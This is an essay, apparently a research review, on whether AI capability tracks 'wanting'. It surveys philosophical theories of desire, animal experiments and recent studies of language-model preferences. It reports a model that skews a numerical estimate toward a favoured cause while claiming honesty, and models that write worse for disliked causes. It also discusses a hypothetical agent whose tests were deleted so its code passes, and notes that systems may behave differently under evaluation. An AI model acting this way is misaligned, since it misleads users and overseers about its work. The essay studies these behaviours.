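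Researchers look for common factors with techniques such as principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight.

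The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

The number of factors depends on which models and benchmarks researchers include. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies the work of Zhou and colleagues, one earlier study found three factors and another found only one. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each model against fixed levels of demand, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

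Differences in release date can also exaggerate the common factor. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. If researchers test models from 2023 and 2026 on coding and chemistry benchmarks, the newer models will probably score higher on both, even if the two skills have little to do with each other.

The common factor has at least two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, a single underlying ability improves performance on every task. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

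If there is one underlying ability, we can infer something from a high score on a linear scale about how a system would do on untested tasks, but much less if developers improved each ability separately. Even a strong common factor among hard benchmarks would not show that abilities build on one another in a fixed order, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics without being able to store a new memory.

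### Competence and wanting

A strong common factor shows that abilities rise together across the tested models. It can't show that wanting rises with them, because the tests don't measure wanting. A model can score highly on mathematics problems whether or not it has any state that favours solving them.

The capability profiles don't measure what a system wants. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning only 1 point out of 100, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that their definition leaves out autonomous agency. Of the 18 scales used by Zhou and colleagues, the closest to wanting is modelling other minds, which includes reasoning about other people's desires, but a model could excel at that without wanting anything itself.

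Time horizons don't measure wanting either. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* points out that they show how much a system can do when told to act, but not whether it acts without being told. The scale therefore scores systems from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, once while they are working for a user and once while they are idle. Claude Code, a coding agent, averaged 2.29 when working and 0.57 when idle, and its idle activity came from schedules that users had set.

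These scores are provisional. One person assigned them all, and that person also developed the companion system that scored highest. Acting without instructions is also different from wanting, since a soldier waiting for orders may want a great deal.

Competence and wanting might still rise together. To find out, researchers would have to measure something relevant to wanting in many models, such as how they respond when an outcome loses its value, and compare the results with the models' ECI scores. They would need to compare models of similar age, because any two measures that rose between 2023 and 2026 would be correlated over that period.

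### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a score that looks closer to wanting. They define intentionality as a pattern of behaviour, not as consciousness, and their Functional Intentionality Test rates five aspects of it from 0 to 4:

- *Purpose*: behaviour organised around a stable objective.
- *Foresight*: anticipating later consequences.
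- *Volition*: starting actions that go beyond following a prompt.
- *Temporal commitment*: persisting over time and through interruptions.
- *Coherence*: choosing steps that fit the system's ends and its explanations.

The overall score is the ordinary average. A score below 1 puts a system in level 0, from 1 up to 2 in level 1, from 2 up to 3 in level 2, from 3 up to 3.6 in level 3, and 3.6 or more in level 4.

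A system that scores 0 for purpose and 4 on the other four dimensions averages (0 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 5 = 3.2, which is level 3. A system that scores 3 on all five averages 3.0, which is also level 3. The test therefore rates a system with no stable objective as slightly more intentional than one that is strong on every dimension.

A system like the first may be impossible, because it is hard to see what a system without a purpose could persist at or what its steps could be coherent with. But if high scores for commitment and coherence require some purpose, the average counts purpose more than once. The scoring rule also doesn't exclude high scores for commitment and coherence with no purpose, and raters who judged each dimension on a separate task might well produce that combination.

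Two simple rules could replace the average. A *minimum rule* gives a system the lowest of its five scores. A *purpose gate* gives zero to any system with no purpose and gives every other system the average of its scores. Dung's gate similarly requires goal-directedness before other dimensions count. The table lists the scores in the order above.

| Scores | Average (level) | Minimum | Average with a gate on purpose |
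|---|---|---|---|
| (0,4,4,4,4) | 3.2 (3) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,4,4,4,4) | 3.4 (3) | 1 | 3.4 |
| (3,3,3,3,3) | 3.0 (3) | 3 | 3.0 |
| (4,4,4,4,0) | 3.2 (3) | 0 | 3.2 |
| (4,0,0,0,0) | 0.8 (0) | 0 | 0.8 |

The minimum rule ranks the system that scores 3 on every dimension highest, but it treats each dimension as essential. A system with a strong purpose and no coherence therefore gets the same score as one with nothing at all. This is too strict for wanting, because people can want things and still pursue them incoherently.

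The gate singles out purpose, which fits wanting better, since a state that favours no outcome is not a want. Its weakness is that the result jumps from 0 to 3.4 between the first two rows, when the score for purpose changes from 0 to 1. A small disagreement between raters at the bottom of one scale can therefore largely determine the result. Passing the gate also shows only purposive behaviour, because the test's measure of purpose covers nothing else.

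The averaging rule limits how much one dimension can make up for another. To reach level 4, a system needs at least 18 of the 20 points, so it can't score below 2 on any dimension. But at the other end of the scale, a system with a perfectly stable objective and no other strengths is in level 0, along with systems that have no objective. A simple creature that wanted only one thing might have such a profile.

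Chiappetta and Mahari would reply that they are trying to judge when a system needs closer supervision, not to measure wanting. They describe the levels as provisional bands for governance, not metaphysical claims, and expect the thresholds to differ between uses. A system that starts its own actions and persists through interruptions might need closer supervision even if it has no stable objective, so level 3 could be right for it.

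They don't rely on the average alone either. If a system scores high on volition and temporal commitment but has little foresight, they suggest limiting how long it can run or which tools it can use on its own initiative. That advice depends on the profile, since many different profiles have the same average.

Chiappetta and Mahari's worked example is an imaginary AI system that drafts contracts for a lawyer. They score it at about 3.0, the lower edge of level 3. One point less on any dimension would bring it down to 2.8 and level 2, where they recommend lighter safeguards. A small disagreement between raters could therefore change the recommended safeguards, and Chiappetta and Mahari say that the reliability of human scoring is still unresolved. They call the test a proposal for measurement, not a validated benchmark, and warn that a system might imitate intentional behaviour during an evaluation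 without showing it in ordinary use.

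## Which dimensions matter for wanting

Chiappetta and Mahari chose their five dimensions to help people decide how closely to supervise a machine. To choose dimensions of wanting, we need a theory of what wanting is. Philosophers have proposed several and disagree about which signs of a want are part of it and which only tend to accompany it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will probably make herself a cup. She also enjoys the thought of tea, keeps thinking about it, and judges that tea would be a good idea. Most theories of desire treat one of these effects as essential and the others only as evidence of the desire.

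### Four theories of desire

On the *motivational theory*, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this the main dogma about desire, because philosophers often assume it and rarely defend it in detail.

The simplest version counts too many dispositions as wants. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva (2021) therefore defines wanting X as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring X about if one's beliefs, perceptions and memories about how to get it were correct. Someone who wants to visit Canada might save money, look up flights or write to a cousin in Toronto, depending on what they think will get them there. They still want to go while they are asleep, because a disposition can exist when nothing is triggering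 it.

A habit is more rigid than a want. Since childhood, Pineda-Oliva has paced up and down while answering the phone, and the ringing always triggers the same behaviour. On the motivational theory, persistence by varied means is therefore essential to wanting, while pleasure in the outcome, or a belief that the outcome is good, is only evidence of wanting.

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't do it to hear music, the news, or anything else. Quinn thought this state would give him no reason to turn on radios. Critics of the motivational theory conclude that this character, known as Radioman, is disposed to turn on radios but has no desire to.

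Pineda-Oliva replies that Radioman does want to turn on radios. People sometimes do things, such as following a bird's flight, for no further purpose, and we explain this by saying that they want to. Pineda-Oliva also imagines a variant in which Radioman is disposed to be in noisy places, and would turn on a radio, open a window onto the traffic or start singing. We would readily say that he wanted noise. If Radioman protests that he detests turning on radios, he is like an addict who claims to detest a drug while taking it, because both want something and also want not to want it.

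The noise example is persuasive, but only because it adds varied means to the same end. Quinn's Radioman always responds to a silent radio in the same way, which is more like pacing when the phone rings. Quinn doesn't say what Radioman would do if someone had unplugged the radio. If he looked for a socket, and then for batteries, we would have good reason to call his state a desire, but if he kept turning the knob, it would look like a habit by Pineda-Oliva's own test. The bird-watcher is also a doubtful comparison, because Pineda-Oliva admits that a bird-watcher may see some good in following the bird, while Radioman sees none in turning on radios.

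On the *evaluative theory*, to want something is for it to appear good, though not necessarily morally good. Turning on the radio does not appear good to Radioman, so he would not want to do it however inventive he was with batteries. Action is only evidence that something appears good. The closest dimension we can test is *sensitivity to an outcome's current value*, because on this theory a want should fade when the thing wanted no longer appears good.

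Rats are a problem for this theory because they seem to want to get away from cats, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that they represent anything as good. Satisfied desires are another problem. Someone who wants to ask the boss for a pay rise no longer wants to after asking, although having asked may still seem good. Pineda-Oliva argues that the motivational theory explains this better, because we would not expect people to be disposed to bring about what they believe has already happened.

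On the *pleasure theory*, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. On this theory, *felt valence*, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience, is essential to wanting, and action is only evidence of it. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan describes the Weather Watchers, creatures imagined by the philosopher Galen Strawson. They cannot move, but sunshine fills them with hope and heavy storms frighten them. It seems natural to say that they want sunshine. If so, even the minimal description of wanting is too strict, because it requires a state that helps drive behaviour.

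*AI Wellbeing* objects that someone could want to do the right thing out of duty and take no pleasure in it. Pleasure may also be an effect of desire, felt when we get what we want, rather than the desire itself.

Timothy Schroeder thinks action and pleasure are both effects of something more basic. On his *reward-learning theory*, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Roughly, Nora wants tea because her brain treats tea as a reward and strengthens whatever led to it. Learning is essential to wanting, and acting and feeling are evidence of it. A creature that could neither move nor feel could therefore want things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many people are likely to find outlandish. Tan accepts this and argues that programs trained by reinforcement learning can plausibly have desires.

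Patrick Butlin's article on machine learning in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022) explains what is special about this kind of training. AlexNet, a program that classifies pictures, received the correct label after each guess. DQN, a program that plays Atari games, received only changes in the score, so it had to learn which earlier moves had made the later points possible. It estimates how much reward will follow from each action, and after each move it corrects the estimate in the direction of

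R + γQ′ − Q

where R is the reward it has just received, Q is its estimate for the action it has just taken, Q′ is its estimate for the best action now available, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards.

Suppose every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program changes each estimate by half the error. If the last move of a game earns 10 points, the error is 10 and the estimate for that move rises to 5. In the next game, an earlier move earns nothing but makes the last move available. The error for the earlier move is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The program now favours a move that earns no points itself. Butlin argues that systems trained this way have goals, while those trained on correct labels do not.

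But a program like this stores estimates for actions. If the last move stopped earning points, the program would keep favouring the earlier move until further games had lowered its estimates. A system can therefore learn from rewards without being very sensitive to an outcome's current value.

### What experiments on animals show

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made the rats ill to give some an aversion to the food they had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats were later tested with a lever that no longer delivered food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

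Pressing brought no food during the test, so the rats could not have been learning then that it now led to something nasty. Later tests confirmed that the control rats had acquired an equally strong aversion, so illness alone does not explain the difference. The rats' pressing seems to have depended on what they remembered it producing and on how much they now valued that food.

The results are more complicated when a rat has to do two things in a row. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever, in a fixed order, for a sugar solution. They gave half the rats an injection that causes illness straight after a session with sugar, and the other half the same injection six hours later, when it should not put them off the sugar. In a test without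 sugar the next day, the rats injected straight away did the second action less often, but the first no less often. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness also did the first action less often.

Before that second taste, one action suggests that a rat has lost interest in the sugar, while the other suggests that it hasn't. Balleine and colleagues think different processes control the two actions. The difference between the actions is some evidence that desire is not one simple state. One could reply that the rat has a single desire for sugar, and that a change in the sugar's value affects some actions sooner than others.

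Trade-offs, by contrast, seem to be evidence of a single system for comparing wants. Balasko and Cabanac (1998), in *Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict*, gave young iguanas a warm refuge with ordinary food and put tastier lettuce out in the cold. They also ran the experiment in which rats accepted more cold for sweeter sugar. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, had already argued that an animal needs a common currency to rank competing needs, and that this currency is pleasure.

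The rats' choices show that sweetness and cold affect a single decision, but not that the rats compare pleasure. Two separate tendencies, one to approach sugar and one to avoid cold, could produce the same pattern if the stronger one always won. A sweeter solution would strengthen the tendency to approach, so the rats would tolerate more cold. Birch and colleagues note that the rats had to combine information from different senses, an ability researchers have often linked to consciousness but which may not strictly require consciousness. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) report in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that very different pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuits in humans. That supports a common currency for pleasure, but wanting may work differently.

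Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, distinguished wanting a reward from enjoying it. They removed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger that researchers had linked to pleasure, from two regions of rats' brains. The rats could still enjoy tastes, which researchers judge from reactions such as the rhythmic tongue movements that human babies also make when they taste something sweet. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is responsible for *incentive salience*, which makes a reward attractive to pursue, and not for pleasure or for learning about rewards.

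Animals can also pursue food without enjoying it more. *Hypothalamic Cooling Elicits Eating* reports that cooling part of the brain made rats eat but did not change their facial reactions to taste. Tan describes another experiment in which electrical stimulation made rats eat without showing the usual signs of pleasure.

Wanting and liking, as these researchers use the words, usually go together but depend on partly different processes. This counts against the view of the philosopher Carolyn Morillo, who identified desires with episodes of pleasure and those episodes with the release of dopamine. The Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* now lists dopamine among the things that turned out not to cause pleasure. Other pleasure theorists can still say that a rat that eats without enjoyment is like Radioman, driven to do something that it does not really want.

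The evidence on Schroeder's theory is mixed. Schroeder identifies desire with a kind of learning that dopamine drives, whereas Berridge and Robinson separate dopamine's role from reward learning. But Tan cites an experiment in which researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated the cells that release dopamine. The rats' brains became better at processing that tone, and blocking the dopamine receptors prevented the change. Schroeder could also keep the theory without the claim about dopamine, since some other mechanism might drive the learning.

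### A working list

None of these theories is clearly established, so a profile of wanting should record what different theories count as essential and let readers apply the theory they accept. It should also describe how strong and lasting a want is. The six dimensions below cover most of this.

*Sensitivity to an outcome's current value* is on the list because a state that favours food, and not just the act of pressing a lever, should weaken when the food becomes unattractive. But a low score does not show that a want is absent. In a study that Tan describes, heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose they had rated as worthless, but would not do the same for saline. It is hard to deny that they wanted the morphine in some sense.

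*Persistence by varied means*, which is changing method when the old one fails, separates wants from habits. Lee and McShea's persistence and plasticity instead measure how directly something moves towards a goal. A good test would block the usual method and leave open another that the system knows about but has never used for this purpose. For instance, a rat that has already learned that pulling a chain opens the food store might find its usual lever jammed.

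*Trade-offs in a common currency* show how a want compares with a system's other wants. We could score how many considerations the system weighs and how finely it weighs them, which Birch and colleagues call evaluative bandwidth and acuity. But choices alone are weak evidence. Pineda-Oliva points out that someone who has to choose between two things they dislike may prefer one without wanting it, so a good test would also let the system refuse both. A refusal to trade shouldn't always lower the score, because a parent who would accept nothing in exchange for a child's safety presumably wants it very much.

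*Effort that rises with what is at stake* measures how strongly a system wants something. In *Ghrelin's effects on food motivation in rats*, rats learned to press a lever for chow, then received sugar pellets in a session where each further pellet required more presses. They pressed more and earned more pellets. But rats used to sugar earned about as many pellets as before when they were switched to chow. Effort may therefore reflect what an animal is used to as well as the reward on offer. It also depends on fatigue and on how hard the action is, so it is safest to compare one system's efforts for different rewards.

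*Stability across contexts* helps to show that a want belongs to the system and is not just a response to how someone has set up a situation. If a person expresses a wish to visit Canada only when the question mentions maple syrup, we might doubt that they want to go. Some changes should end a want, as eating lunch ends hunger, but a stable want should survive changes that affect neither the outcome's value nor whether the system already has it. A sudden craving for a mango that lasts only a minute is still a want, but it would score low on stability.

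*Felt or functional valence* covers two things that should have separate scores. Felt valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Functional valence is an internal signal that serves some of the same functions, such as marking things as good or bad and directing attention or choice accordingly, whether or not the system feels anything. *Hedonic quality or reward?* describes a robot in which a stand-in for pleasure changes how it perceives things that would meet its internal needs. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that the pleasures we feel also carry information about value and so guide decisions. If this is right, functional valence may be part of felt valence, but finding it in a robot would not show that the robot feels anything.

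None of the four theories makes trade-offs, effort or stability essential. A system could therefore score low on all three and still want something, but the want would be isolated, weak or fleeting.

Someone who accepts Schroeder's theory would add a seventh dimension, learning driven by the outcome. The list omits it because a person whose brain stopped learning from rewards this morning would presumably still want lunch. Schroeder might reply that this intuition comes from our ordinary picture of desire, which the theory is meant to correct. Learning still plays some part in the listed dimensions, because an animal often has to learn an outcome's new value before it can respond to that value. The rats in the second experiment by Balleine and colleagues had to taste the sugar again before they cut back on the earlier action.

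### Why efficacy and competence drop out

The patient with locked-in syndrome shows why efficacy, which is on several lists of the dimensions of agency, doesn't belong on this one. Suppose she wants someone to open the window. She cannot do it herself, so she has no efficacy in Dung's sense, but she may still score high on all six dimensions. She stops wanting the window open when rain starts to blow in. If the nurse misreads one signal, she tries another. She would rather have fresh air than a second pillow, she signals for longer when the room is very hot, and she wants the same thing whichever nurse is on duty. The stuffy air is unpleasant to her, and she would feel relief if someone opened the window.

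A patient who could not even move her eyes would be a harder case for the motivational theory. Tan argues that nothing can have a disposition to act without the ability to act, because otherwise we would have to say that people are disposed to walk through walls. If Tan is right, this patient has no disposition to open the window or ask someone else to. The motivational theory then implies that she doesn't want it open, which seems false. The motivational theorist can reply that she still has the disposition and the paralysis only stops her from acting on it, just as sleep stops a traveller from booking a flight.

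The philosopher Federico Lauria goes further and imagines a Romeo so depressed that he has lost every disposition to act but still wants Juliet to do well. Pineda-Oliva doubts that this is conceivable. Whoever is right, we shouldn't score a paralysed patient zero for persistence or effort just because she doesn't act. We lack the behavioural data to score her, so we would have to look for other evidence, such as brain activity.

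Competence doesn't matter for wanting, for a similar reason. If a rat's memory for mazes improved, it would reach the food sooner, but it would not want the food any more. Nor would it want the food more if it got better at long-range planning.

Competence is hard to keep out of the scores entirely, because a system that knows only one way to get food cannot try another. A fair test of persistence would therefore measure whether the system tries the alternatives it knows, not how many it knows or whether they work. A clumsy animal that tries both of its methods should not score lower than a skilful one that tries five of its twenty.

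### Genuine desires and thin goals

Some philosophers think a system could do well on nearly all of these dimensions and still lack the kind of desire that matters. *AI Wellbeing* discusses Chris Heathwood's distinction between a bare disposition to pursue something and *genuine attraction* to it. Heathwood asks which desires make a life go better when satisfied. Derek Parfit imagined a harmless addictive drug that causes neither pleasure nor pain. Someone who took it every morning would satisfy a strong desire each day, but their life would not seem any better for it.

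What makes an attraction genuine is disputed. One suggestion in *AI Wellbeing* is that the disposition must come from reasoning towards the agent's basic goals. This would exclude addiction and rote habit but include many AI agents. One agent in the paper lived in a simulated town, and its initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do. But given Radioman's goal instead, it would have reasoned just as carefully about how to find radios. The suggestion helps to show whether an action comes from a goal in the normal way, but not whether the agent genuinely has that goal.

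Others hold that only conscious beings can want anything. Strawson thinks that without consciousness, a state cannot be about anything, and so cannot be a desire for anything. On this view, felt valence is necessary for desire, so a system that feels nothing has no desires, however it scores on the other five dimensions. *AI Wellbeing* replies that if intelligent aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. This shows at most that we would attribute desires to the aliens before settling whether they were conscious. Strawson could say that we would withdraw the attribution if we learned that they felt nothing.

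A middle position is that unconscious systems can have desires but not genuine ones. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* finds that several existing accounts of genuine desire fit our intuitions about particular cases badly. It proposes two others that it says fit better, and both suggest that if AI systems can have desires at all, they can have genuine ones.

Another objection concerns the goals themselves. *Desire homuncularism* quotes the philosopher Keith Frankish's description of minds that are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a great deal but want little or nothing. AlphaGo, for example, has a very complex model of Go, but its goal is *referentially thin*, meaning that it is only weakly tied to anything in the world. A thermostat's goal is thin in the same way, and the goals of large language models may be too.

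*Desire homuncularism* compares a corporation with a club of volunteers. A corporation that pursues only profit keeps the same goal when it replaces an employee, and someone could fake its success by changing numbers in a spreadsheet. A club's goals come from its members, so they change when members join or leave, and faking its success would require fooling all the members, who want different things. The paper argues that genuine caring is like the club, because complex desires must be built from parts that have simpler desires of their own. Living things may be built this way. The paper allows that a machine could be too, but expresses doubt that present language models are.

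The comparison makes it plausible that a goal with many independent sources is harder to fake. But a goal that is easy to fake may still be a real want. Heroin fakes some of the effects of success in the human brain, and humans still want things. The comparison also doesn't show that the parts of a system must have desires, because a system could check its success in several independent ways even if none of the parts doing the checking wanted anything.

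Thinness may therefore be better treated as a matter of degree, which we can partly test. Suppose a coding agent's program passes every test, but the agent then discovers that this is only because someone deleted the tests the program used to fail. If the agent's goal is a working program, it should go back and fix the faults, but if its goal is only a report that all the tests have passed, it already has what it wants.

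## Whether these dimensions come apart in language models

The coding agent with the deleted tests is imaginary, but researchers have run real experiments on whether language models try harder for outcomes they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran the most thorough of these. (This is not the Zhou who rated questions on 18 scales.)

The researchers started with *elicited preferences*, which are rankings of outcomes inferred from a system's choices between pairs of them. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, chose between outcomes in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given country, or animals of a given species. In the fourth, they were political policies.

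Zhou and Ackerman used each model's choices in a domain to estimate a utility for every outcome. The more one outcome's utility exceeds another's, the more likely the model should be to choose it. They tested the estimates on 5 per cent of the pairs, which they had held back. The estimates predicted 94.4 per cent of those choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every domain. The rankings differed between models. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked saving 60 giraffes above saving one human, while MiMo V2.5 Pro ranked saving one human above every option that involved another species.

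Some of this coherence is easy to achieve, because the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. But the estimates also predicted 92.1 per cent of choices between policies, which have no such numbers to compare.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Next, the models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman gave each model pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece of writing in each pair was better, without seeing the outcomes.

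Excluding ties, the writing done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. We would expect 50 per cent if the outcome made no difference. The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The preferred side did not reliably win more often as the difference in utility grew, either. It won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the largest differences, but its win rate did not rise steadily to that figure. Even that result might not mean that models try harder for what they like. They may instead have written worse for policies they strongly disliked, since the lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion.

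This result could have more mundane explanations. Perhaps the judges couldn't tell good writing from bad, or the models couldn't vary the quality of their work or ignored the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check.

In the first, both prompts offered the same outcome, a healthcare project at a children's hospital, but one also urged the model to make its best effort. Responses to that prompt won 76.8 per cent of the time (71.8 to 81.8), and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. So the models could write better when urged to, and the judges could detect the difference.

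In the second, one prompt described the model as "world-class" at the task and the other described it as "skilled". The "world-class" version won 61.2 per cent of the time, although neither prompt included a request for more effort. The method can therefore detect the effect of a very small change in wording.

The third comparison tested whether the models responded to the sponsor at all. One prompt said that winning would fund something harmful, and the other described the same competition without a sponsor. After Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals, the writing for the harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time (35.7 to 45.3). Models evidently respond to what a sponsor will fund, at least when it is harmful enough.

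This last result makes the main finding harder to interpret. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that the models had probably been trained to reject, and did not check where each model would rank them. If the models would rank them at the bottom, a strong preference against an outcome can reduce the quality of a model's work. But the lower quality might also reflect a partial refusal, in which the model complies but writes less. The essays for harmful causes were about 15 words shorter.

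The main result doesn't rule out a small effect, since its confidence interval extends to 3.6 points above chance. Urging the models to try harder raised the figure by 26.8 points, so any average effect of preferred outcomes is probably less than about a seventh as large. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that paired choices do not reveal desires that motivate models the way similar preferences motivate animals. They add that they could not afford to test the most capable models, and that preferences might affect behaviour in other settings.

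### Preferences between tasks

Someone can have preferences between outcomes or between tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences between tasks in 20 models from ten developers. The models had to start work on whichever task they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting, and others were creative, like writing crossword clues. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same amount of output. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

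In another, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from the website Quora and added 20 artificial ones, designed to prompt the sort of thing that models write when they can write whatever they like. Nearly every model liked these "leisure" questions best. All 20 avoided questions that asked for ethical judgements or for recommendations of products. To express the strength of these preferences, Wang and colleagues used Elo points, as in chess ratings. If one option is *d* points above another, the model should choose it with probability

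1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The most and least popular kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart. With a 600-point gap, the model would choose the more popular kind 97 per cent of the time.

The word "leisure" may suggest too much, however. The artificial questions came from what models already tend to write, so models may choose to answer them because of that same tendency. The aversion to tedium is more surprising, because developers train models to be helpful and many users want help with tedious work.

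More capable models also had more coherent preferences. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's choices formed a circle, as when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the Quora questions, circles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with correlations of 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for tasks from real occupations.

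The evidence on coherence is weaker than it looks, because some models tend to pick an option for its position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for the occupational tasks, and the second could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues consider the full results more representative, since circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for describing choices, but the results without those models matter more for judging what models want, because a habit of picking the first option is not a want.

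Wang and colleagues also gave models up to ten turns of "free time" with a web browser and other tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more in these sessions.

None of this shows whether models do a task better when they prefer it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked at choice and effort together in five older models, including GPT-4o. The models rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. They gave counting from one to a billion a low rating and explaining computer code a high one. When a model rated the same task twice, its ratings were usually similar, with an average correlation of 0.88.

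In separate sessions, the experimenters prompted the models to choose between pairs of these tasks and carry out the one they chose, but stopped them as soon as they had chosen. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher than the other on average. When the models did tasks individually, their ratings also correlated with another language model's estimates of their effort (0.31 to 0.44).

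The link with effort may partly reflect ability. The list included tasks that a language model can't do, such as physical ones. The models' ratings also depended partly on how well they expected to do. No model can count to a billion in one answer, for example, so the low rating for that task would coincide with a poor result however motivated the model was. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by comparing the same task with different outcomes.

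Nahum and colleagues also added incentives and discouragement to the tasks. Promising a model $1,000 raised its reported motivation, but incentives had mixed effects on effort and performance. Threatening a loss of money usually worked better than promising a gain. Discouragement reliably reduced effort and performance, but one of the discouraging prompts told the model there was "no point in trying hard". That is close to an instruction not to try, so its effect is weak evidence about wanting, as is the effect of Zhou and Ackerman's instruction to make an effort.

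### Preferences that affect behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five unnamed models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. Each model gave almost the same ranking whether it compared recipients in pairs or ranked them all at once, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between the two rankings.

The models then advised users on where to donate, and their advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. But recommending a charity is very similar to saying that you prefer it, so this is weak evidence that the preference motivates anything.

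The other tests were more demanding. In one, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each correct answer would help a user win money for one of the recipients. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no reliable difference. The clearest improvement was tiny, from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent correct. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

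In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found more of an effect. They told AI agents to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each agent tried. They separately asked the models how much they would like a donation to go to each recipient. The number of attempts correlated with this stated preference at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were only about 15 recipients, so the two smaller correlations are not strong evidence on their own, and Betley and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. It is still the best evidence so far that models put more effort into outcomes they prefer.

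Another of their experiments asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user wanted the most accurate figure, but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was under 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then kept lowering its figure for spots per giraffe until the total was 36 million. It repeatedly stated that it was giving an honest estimate.

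The model may have been trying to please the user, who would presumably rather help a good cause. Betley and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by having models pick at random between two activities for a user. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had said it liked (correlation 0.81), but its picks matched its ratings of what would be good for the user almost as well (0.80). For most of the models with a bias, their own preferences explained the picks better, but for Claude Opus 4.8 the user's welfare was the better explanation.

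### How these results fit together

The experiments measure different things, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What the models preferred | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Some tasks over others | Which task they chose | Strong preferences |
| Nahum and colleagues | Some tasks over others | Choice and judged effort | Clear link with choice, moderate link with effort |
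| Slama and colleagues | Some recipients over others | Advice and accuracy | Strong link with advice, little or none with accuracy |
| Betley and colleagues | Some recipients over others | Attempts to send money | Moderate link |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Some distant outcomes over others | Quality of writing | No reliable link |

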